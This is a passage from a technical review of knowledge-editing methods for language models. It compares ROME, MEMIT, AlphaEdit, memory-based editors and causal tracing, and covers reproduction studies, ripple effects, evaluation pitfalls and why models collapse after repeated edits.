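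Liu and colleagues attribute part of this movement to C. C⁻¹ enlarges differences in directions where ordinary keys rarely vary, and the differences between two wordings can lie in those directions. Replacing C with the identity cut the movement to about 17, within the limit. They also argue that C is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because a low average doesn't rule out close neighbours like q in the 2×2 example, and small overlaps can add up over thousands of edits.

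### AlphaEdit: changes that avoid chosen keys

MEMIT weighs errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on the protected keys. They multiply the change by a projection matrix P, which deletes the part of any vector that lies along those keys. With K₀ holding the protected keys, PK₀ = 0, and therefore

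(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the 2×2 example, protecting q = (0.6,0.8) leaves only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8,−0.6). The projection of k onto this direction is Pk = (0.64,−0.48). Using Pk in place of C⁻¹k in ROME's formula gives the row (1,−0.75) and the change [[−1,0.75],[2,−1.5]]. The edited matrix returns the new value (0,2) for k and still returns (0.6,0.8) for q, so the related fact is preserved.

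The change is 25% larger than the unprotected one, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also moves the output for the unprotected key (0,1) to (0.75,−0.5). ROME's formula would approach the same result if q appeared more and more often in the sample used to compute C. Protecting a second, independent key would make any edit impossible, because no free direction would remain in two dimensions.

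AlphaEdit's full formula handles batches and also limits interference with earlier edits, whose keys are in K_p:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The I comes from a penalty on the size of the change, so the edit is no longer exact. In the small example, this version would close only 39% of the gap, because kᵀPk is 0.64. With longer key vectors, the share approaches 100%.

Fang and colleagues compute P once for each edited layer, from the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. These keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so the researchers treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that resembles the sample.

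When used to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for success and 94.2 for paraphrase, while MEMIT scored about 65 on both. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score was 67.9, better than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5, so many related facts changed despite AlphaEdit's projection. In GPT-J, MEMIT's success score was already 98.6, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was its neighbourhood score of 75.5, compared with MEMIT's 63.6.

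### Reproducing AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran these experiments in June 2026 with the published code. On all three original models (Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J), the success, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores on CounterFact were within about one point of the originals, and the ZsRE scores were within about two.

The scores for generated text did not match those in the original paper. Fluency was 8 to 15% lower, and consistency for Llama 3 8B was 3.4 instead of 32.4. The measurement is part of the cause, because even the unedited Llama scored 3.6 instead of 24.1. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the code's text generator, which may misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it improved the text from unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. They could not determine whether AlphaEdit or the code is responsible.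 The success score doesn't help determine this, because a model may rank "Paris" above "Seattle" and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph about the tower.

AlphaEdit also worked on some newer models. Success after 2,000 edits was 99.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 45.3 for Gemma-2-2B and 48.9 for Phi-3-3.8B. Gemma's accuracy on ZsRE fell from 10.9% before editing to 0.4% after.

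Gemma-2 rescales an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change calculated for a plain addition ends up the wrong size. This could well explain why the edits fail. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the rescaling also breaks the protection of old facts, but that doesn't follow, because if a change leaves a key's output exactly the same, the rescaled output is the same too.

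For Phi-3, the researchers suspect the trouble comes from the way the model merges several of its other matrices into one. The test may be at fault instead, because before any editing, Phi-3 gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Yet it wrote factually sound text when left to continue a prompt.

The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan went on to 10,000. This table shows their success scores on CounterFact alongside scores from 0 to 1 on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge:

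| Model | Success, 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | MMLU, no edits | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the protection starts to fail at around 5,000 edits, possibly because the free directions run out. But a fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems at least as likely as a real collapse. All four models' success scores drop to chance level at 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J's is back at 97.8 after 5,000 more, and further edits should not repair a damaged model. Llama 3 8B also did nearly as well on MMLU at 5,000 edits as it had before. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is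 real.

The later decline of Llama 3 8B is more convincing because it shows up on several tests. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, its score also fell from 0.61 to 0.08 on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 0.84 to 0.33 on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3.2 3B had lost most of its MMLU score after 1,000 edits, well inside the range that the original paper called safe. Its success score does not reflect this loss, since it was 97.5 at 2,000 edits.

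### Learned editors and external stores

MEND (Mitchell et al., 2021) replaces the hand-derived formula with a small trained network. Fine-tuning on a single correction produces a gradient for each weight matrix, but applying that gradient directly tends to make the model overfit. MEND's network turns the gradient into a better update.

A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to process. But for each token, the gradient is the product of one column δ and one row uᵀ, just like a ROME edit. The network therefore needs only the 20,000 numbers in δ and u. It returns new versions of both, and their product, times a learned step size α, becomes the edit:

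W_edited = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

Mitchell and colleagues train these networks on example edits. One part of the loss rewards the new answer on a reworded question, and the other penalises any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated input. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters, and each later edit is quick. The networks work only with the model they were trained for, and they perform badly on large batches of edits. MEND processed 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits in 98 seconds but left GPT-J almost unchanged. MEND is still used for small corrections. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to models that process medical images and text.

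Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the corrections separately. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which keeps edits as plain text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For each new prompt, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers using the prompt and the corresponding edit. Otherwise the original model answers. SERAC doesn't need access to the original model's weights, so it can also correct a closed model. But it retrieves only one edit per prompt, which is a problem for questions that depend on two.

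GRACE, which *Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced, stores corrections in a codebook attached to one layer of the network. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. If the vector entering the layer falls within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's normal output with the stored value. A new correction far from all existing keys gets its own entry. If it lies near a key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius, and if the answers differ, it splits the region between them. The radius controls the usual trade-off, since a larger one covers more rewordings of a prompt but also more unrelated prompts.

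*WISE* (2024) describes reliability, generalisation and locality as an "impossible triangle" because they are difficult to achieve together. The WISE method keeps the original weights of one MLP layer and writes edits into a copy called the side memory. A router sends each prompt to either the original or the copy. To limit interference among edits, WISE writes groups of them into different parts of the copy's weights and then merges the results.

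A developer can undo a correction in any of these stores by deleting or switching off the stored part, which is harder once many edits share a matrix. But the old fact stays in the original weights, so a store can't keep hazardous knowledge from anyone who has those weights.

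## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 (counting from one), because causal tracing shows strong average effects there. This choice is based on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. But for many of the facts that Hase and colleagues traced, the effect peaked well outside these layers. If the assumption is right, editing layer 6 should work worse for those facts than for others.

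### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took the 652 facts, all of which GPT-J could complete correctly, and used ROME to insert a false answer for each. They repeated this at nine of the model's 28 layers, editing one layer at a time. The score for each edit is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

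If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The scores were then compared with each fact's tracing effect at the edited layer.

A correlation of 1 would mean that edit success and tracing effects rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts with strong tracing effects there. At most other layers it was close to zero.

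Hase and colleagues also measured how well an edit's score can be predicted from its layer, its tracing effect or both. They used R², which is 0 for guessing the average score for every edit and 1 for predicting every score exactly. Values in between give the share of the squared error from guessing the average that the extra information removes. R² was 0.947 with the layer alone, 0.016 with the tracing effect alone and 0.948 with both. Adding the tracing effect to the layer therefore raises the share of error removed by only 0.1 percentage points.

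The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer alone. Edits there could hardly have worked, since ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and after layer 28 no attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

Because so many scores were near the maximum, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score, which uses rewordings, provides a fairer test because the layer accounted for only 27.9% of its variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, still a small gain. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for questions from ZsRE, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues tested only short English statements of fact and no model larger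 than GPT-J.

### Fact Forcing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from tracing, which restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing the true answer or making it more probable. In the closest task, Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject's name, as in tracing, but then changed the weights until the model gave the true answer, instead of restoring an internal state. For the Space Needle, the edited model would have to answer "Seattle" even though noise obscures the name. Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing.

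The R² values for some of these tasks were:

| Task | Editing method | Layer | Tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.880 |
| Fact Forcing | ROME | 0.422 | 0.004 | 0.425 |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning one layer | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.724 |
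| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

When fine-tuning is used for Fact Forcing, there is a positive relationship that is too consistent to be chance, but tracing adds only about three points to what the layer already predicts. Editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than following each fact's trace. For erasure, the result that matters most for unlearning, knowing a fact's location made no practical difference, although one might expect it to help more with deleting a fact than with writing over it.

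### Why an edit can work in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five layers each add one unit to the residual stream in favour of "Seattle". ROME can outweigh them by making another layer add more than five units in favour of "Paris", without finding or changing the original five. If so, the old fact is still in the weights after the edit. This may not matter when the goal is to update an outdated fact, such as who is prime minister, but it does when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge.

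The other explanation is that tracing follows how information flows through the model, which may not show where the weights store it. A small demonstration in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) supports this. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The weights were the same each time. The model might store the fact in several places and use different ones for different prompts, but even then a single trace would be a poor guide to where to edit.

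Both explanations also weaken a common check on localisation, in which researchers edit the suspected location and see whether the answer changes. ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, so success at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

Some newer methods still choose layers by tracing. For example, *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect in each model. Choosing one range for a whole model is easier to justify than choosing a layer for each fact, because tracing only has to be right on average across facts.

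### Agreement on average

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested that weaker assumption on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Such models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each model, applied an adapted version of MEMIT, and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effect.

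Rank correlation was used to compare the order of the layers by tracing effect with their order by editing success. It was 0.98 for LLaDA, so the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit. It was only 0.33 for Dream, because edits still worked well in layers past the point where the tracing effect had faded. Inaccurate tracing doesn't seem to be the reason, since two other localisation methods, one based on gradients and one that switches off MLP layers, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing on Dream.

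The LLaDA result compares averages over many facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Tracing can identify a good range of layers for a typical fact without helping anyone choose a layer for one particular fact, such as one about the Space Needle. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, which makes both curves smooth, and two smooth curves that rise and fall in roughly the same places will correlate strongly. Park and Jo themselves chose layers by trying them out, and the best windows were layers 4 to 7 in both diffusion models, 1 to 4 in Llama 3 and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5.

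The choice of token mattered more. In three further diffusion models, edits succeeded 91 to 96% of the time at the subject's last token, compared with 62 to 68% at its first token and 33 to 65% just after the subject. Tracing usually points to the last token, and Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to this position. But tracing is not completely reliable for choosing the token either. In DiffuGPT-m, the smallest model, the tracing effect peaked at the first token, where edits succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

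Editing the right location does not guarantee success. In Park and Jo's experiments, lengthening the new answer from one token to four reduced the success rate from 92% to 27% in LLaDA, but only from 98% to 89% in Llama 3. They had optimised the edit for a blank answer, but LLaDA also has to continue from partly filled answers. When they optimised for these too, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose to 73%, even though they edited the same layers.

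### Layer choice in speech and image models

Tracing was better at showing where to edit in the speech model that Chung and colleagues studied, where layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave more successful and more specific edits. In the audio encoder, tracing selected the same late layers (27 to 29) for the first and last words of the subject, and edits based on the first word, which had the stronger effect, scored higher. In the language model, edits based on the last word worked better. Chung and colleagues conclude that tracing is a useful guide, but they compared only a few settings and did not test whether the trace for an individual fact predicts how well that fact can be edited.

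For models that process images and text, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared three ways of choosing layers for a learned editor similar to MEND. They measured how often the edited model correctly answered logically related questions about the same image, and how often its answers to unrelated questions about that image stayed the same:

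| Layers edited | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last three | 70.90 | 19.83 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 75.01 | 17.43 |
| Chosen separately for each input | 76.25 | 19.66 |

Tracing improved the first score by about four points, and choosing layers for each input added just over one more. Neither better protected unrelated answers. Gu and colleagues report no error bars. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since a fixed set of middle layers might have done as well as the traced ones. It is unclear which model they tested, because the table is labelled Gemma 3 but its first row is identical to their main results for MEND on another model, InternVL3.5.

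The method that chooses layers for each input measures how much each MLP layer in the second half of the model raises the probability of the *new* answer, then edits the layers that raise it most. Because it doesn't look for the old fact, its small advantage over causal tracing may come from finding layers where the new answer is easy to strengthen. The method takes about 5 milliseconds per example, while causal tracing took more than six minutes.

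### Different kinds of learning

The best place for a change also depends on what the model has to learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained LoRA matrices in an early, middle or late quarter of Llama 3.1 8B, or in all its layers. They did not trace anything first. For new facts, they measured accuracy on direct questions and paraphrases, and then on questions that required the model to apply the fact more widely:

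| Layers trained | Direct questions and paraphrases | Wider application |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |

Training only late layers beat training only early ones by 19.7 and 42.7 points on the two measures. Training all layers was best on both, but models with only late layers trained were 23.8 points better at not applying a fact to similar prompts where it didn't belong. Training late layers also beat training early ones at applying facts more widely in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested.

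Other tasks had different patterns. Early layers were enough to learn a new word for a familiar concept (97.2% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for all layers), but the model then applied the word much less widely. For rules that applied only in certain situations, late layers were better for learning the response and middle layers for learning when to withhold it. Procedures, which are closer to hazardous laboratory knowledge than single facts are, transferred better from middle layers than from early ones.

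The best layers to edit can depend on the method, which may explain why LoRA training works better in late layers while ROME succeeds in early-to-middle ones. LoRA training has to teach the model a new fact from examples, whereas ROME calculates a single change at the subject's name. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading their results as a map of separate modules.

### Targeting the look-up step

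Choosing layers by tracing has improved results by a few points at most, and often not at all. Working out what different parts of the model do during recall helps more. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. They argue that methods that judge components by their effect on the final answer, including causal tracing, tend to select the extraction components. Changing those components can block one route to the answer while leaving the fact accessible through other routes.

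To find the look-up layers for athletes' sports, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal states, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP layers that act through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, with the same number of trainable parameters for the look-up and tracing methods.

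In the main test, Guo and colleagues reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport and then asked about them in multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edit training. Edits to the look-up layers beat the other methods by more than 40% at producing the new answer, averaged over the three models. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the look-up layers.

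After look-up edits, it was also harder for a classifier to read the true sport from the model's internal states. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had used the same kind of classifier to choose the layers. The relearning result is more independent, but it comes from one task. When the researchers changed every athlete in a sport, relearning was too easy to distinguish the methods, and on CounterFact it was too hard. The advantage on multiple-choice questions did extend to CounterFact.

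These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer. An edit that overrides the old fact passes that test but may fail when someone rewords the question or retrains the model.

Other work on unlearning is divided. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from controlled experiments that modifying the parameters identified as holding the knowledge does not reliably remove it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing unlearning methods barely change the parameter vectors that encode a concept, but that disabling those vectors directly does remove the knowledge.

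This question is hard to answer because nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training invented people's personal details into weights chosen beforehand. It scored unlearning methods on how well their changes distinguished these weights from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The best of three existing methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple gradient method given the location scored 0.915, and fewer email addresses resurfaced after further training. However, SimNPO was generally as good at keeping phone and driver's licence numbers from resurfacing, even though it changed weights almost indiscriminately.

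## Can editing keep a model up to date?

Governments change and companies merge, but a model's weights don't change after training ends. Retraining is expensive, so papers on model editing often present editing as the cheap alternative. Keeping a model up to date is a much bigger job than editing a single fact, such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris. It would take thousands of edits, and each one would have to work in ordinary conversation.

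### Why models go out of date

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, but a model may contain little information about the months just before it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) estimated an effective cutoff for separate sources, such as Wikipedia, by checking which dated version of the documents a model predicts best. The effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported ones, because new web crawls contain a lot of old text and deduplication software misses near-copies. A corpus can therefore hold several old versions of a page for each current one.

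Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested newer models with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month, all about financial facts that first became public around then. They described each model's accuracy over time as a high level, a decline and a low level:

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
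| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The measured dates match the stated cutoffs or come later, but they mark the end of the decline in accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its measured date. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives one date for reliable knowledge (February 2025) and another for the training data as a whole (July 2025), and the measured date matches the earlier one. The last five months of text apparently left too little knowledge for the test to detect. Haiku 4.5's measured date is uncertain, because its accuracy only fell from 37% to 27%, when guessing would score 25%, and resampling the questions gave dates from July 2024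 to April 2025. But the pattern makes sense, because people go on writing about an event for years, and a corpus collected soon after the event misses most of what they write.

A model's facts may also date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly and found that the answers did not clearly indicate a single current year.

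### The old answer as the default

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province various old addresses belong to. Twenty knew about the reform, in that they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month, without mentioning any reform, brought six models to 100%, though Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

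Where the date appears also matters. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With reasoning switched off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. When models reasoned first and the date was in the question, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

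So a model can learn a new fact from newer text and still give the old one by default, probably because far more text uses the old names. Editing at least addresses this problem directly, since it changes the model's answer to questions that don't specify a date.

### Consequences that do not follow

When a country gets a new prime minister, many of a model's other answers should change too. The old leader is now a former prime minister. Questions about the prime minister's age, party, birthplace and spouse now refer to the new leader, as does the question of who leads the government in the country's capital. The answers about the capital itself, the head of state and who was prime minister ten years ago should stay the same.

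RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests for these ripple effects. *SUIT* (2025) gives scores for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The sample questions below adapt the benchmark's categories to the prime minister:

| What the question tests | Sample question | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | What office does the new leader hold? | 21.0% | 18.8% |
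| Facts about the new answer | Where was the prime minister born? | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Indirect mentions of the subject | Who is prime minister of the country with this capital? | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | The original question, with the country's official name | 100% | 13.1% |
| Other correct answers | Who else has held the office? | 100% | 7.4% |
| Other facts about the subject | What is the capital? | 59.7% | 22.0% |

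The low scores for logical consequences and indirect mentions make sense, because the edit is tied to the key for the country's name. A question about the new leader contains a different name, which has a different key. A question that mentions only the capital may never produce the country's key at the position where the edit takes effect. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

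The individual figures are less reliable. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% may come from categories with few questions. MEMIT's scores for preserving other facts after a single edit are also suspiciously low, because in Meng and colleagues' tests it kept most neighbouring facts intact even after 10,000 edits.

Newer methods do better, but not by much. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B. With AlphaEdit, the model answered 60% of direct questions correctly, but only 8% of questions that required it to combine facts. With their method, GLIME, the figures were 83% and 18%. GLIME trains the model on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and some general examples of better and worse responses, which help preserve its ordinary behaviour.

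Real events also have consequences that no model could deduce. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all named the successor of every abolished Vietnamese province, but even with a reminder of the reform they gave the new names of only 40 to 65% of renamed wards. A model can't deduce a ward's new name from the province mergers, because officials chose it. To edit in the whole reform, a developer would need the official conversion table and would have to turn each of its more than 10,000 pairs of old and new units into one or more triples.

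### Tests that flattered the methods

Many editing studies score answers with teacher forcing. Suppose the edited answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and treat each name as one token. If the model starts with "Albert", the test marks that token wrong but feeds in "Wilhelm" and checks whether the model predicts "Conrad" next, then feeds in "Conrad" and checks for "Röntgen". The model can score two out of three even though it would have written "Albert Einstein" on its own. The test also stops after the last token of the correct answer, so it doesn't check what the model would have written next.

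Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with ordinary question answering. They built a dataset of 19,249 questions from three standard collections, made one edit at a time, and tested only questions that the model had originally got wrong. Success averaged 38.5% with ordinary question answering, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an existing benchmark, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

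They then changed the test one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as the edit, teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Free generation, up to the right length | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
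| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model continues to a natural stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the largest single drop comes from letting the model finish its answer, although Yang and colleagues emphasise teacher forcing. Edited models often kept repeating the name, or followed a correct answer with false or irrelevant statements. Unedited models can ramble too, so editing may not cause the whole drop. GRACE fails much earlier, as soon as the prompt differs from the one used for the edit. This is expected, because its store only responds to inputs within a small radius.

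Tests of locality have similar problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to Llama 3 8B before any editing. The model's own answers matched the dataset's on only 33%. Yet its teacher-forced score was 37.6% on the questions where the answers differed, almost as high as the 40.6% where they matched. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier words of the expected answer, so a model given "Massachusetts" can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing where the person in the question works.

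They propose comparing the edited model with the original instead. One of their scores is the share of unrelated questions for which the most likely next token stays the same after editing. To test it, they varied the constant that protects old facts in MEMIT, normally 15,000, from 150 to 1.5 million. On CounterFact, the usual neighbourhood score barely changed, ranging from 87.1 to 89.7, while the new score ranged from 74.1 to 95.4. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scores higher than MEMIT on the usual measure (45.3 to 43.3) but lower on the new one (32.6 to 46.0). However, a changed first token does not always mean that the model has lost a fact, because thousands of short-answer edits may simply teach it to start with a name instead of "The".

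### Why repeated edits break a model

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row and tested the results with free generation. Success averaged 9.3% across six methods and three models. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or lower. A simple fine-tuning method did best, at 40.5%, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace this kind of collapse to the norm of the edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If C in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, an edit changes the squared norm by

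‖Ŵ‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the earlier 2×2 example, the edit replaced the value (1,0) with (0,2), and k had length one. The squared norm therefore grew by 4 − 1 = 3, from 2 to 5. Any edit increases the matrix's norm if the new value is longer than the one it replaces.

New values are usually longer than old ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both rise roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖², but the line for new values is steeper. Each edit therefore multiplies ‖W‖² by roughly the same factor, so it grows exponentially. With an invented factor of 1.002, ‖W‖² would be about seven times its original size after 1,000 edits and more than 20,000 times after 5,000. Measurements on Llama 3 and GPT-J during MEMIT editing closely followed an exponential curve. As the matrix grows, later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training, which damages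 answers unrelated to the edits.

### Making edits last

Several older methods limit the size of each change to the matrix, but the values can still grow. Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, instead keeps the direction of each new value and rescales it to a fixed length τ, the typical length for edits to the original model. Edits then stop enlarging the matrix once the old values are about as long as τ.

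They tested NAS on every edit in CounterFact (20,877) and ZsRE (19,086), applying one at a time:

| Model and method | CounterFact success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | ZsRE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NAS | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 96.8 |
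| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J, NAS | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 92.1 |

NAS clearly prevents the collapse of Llama and GPT-J, but Qwen gains little and does slightly worse on paraphrases. The neighbourhood scores are less encouraging. Unedited Llama scores 89.8 and chance is 50, so a score of 60.4 after editing means the edits changed many related facts.

Weight growth is also not the only cause of collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues added NAS to existing editors. With MEMIT, the model still collapsed after about 1,500 edits, compared with 400 without NAS. With AlphaEdit, which had collapsed at 4,000 edits without NAS, the model lasted through all of CounterFact. AlphaEdit's protection of existing keys therefore seems to matter too.

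In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that calculate updates from gradients. The most durable ones keep a running record of the gradients' average and spread, and use it to put each new gradient on a common scale. Early edits helped later ones by making this record more accurate, and the editors collapsed at once without the scaling step. Their own version, StableEdit, made 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, based on real changes to the database Wikidata. It raised success from 24.9% to 72.4%, and success on rewordings from 35.5% to 66.9%.

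StableEdit made its edits in batches of 100, and batching makes a large difference. AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on ZsRE with Llama 3 in Ma and colleagues' batched test, but 22.3% when Liu, Zhu and colleagues made about as many edits one at a time. News brings both single corrections and reforms that change thousands of facts overnight.

Choosing which layers to change for each fact may also help. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' *HiEdit* (2026), a small network learns to make this choice. This improved an existing gradient-based editor by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers. The network learns from how well the edits turn out, so it can succeed without finding where the old fact is stored.

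Longer-lasting edits can still fail when the model generates text freely. Jung and colleagues applied 743 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5 7B with GLIME. The model scored 94.8% under teacher forcing but 41.7% when it generated the answers itself.

### Retrieval and further training

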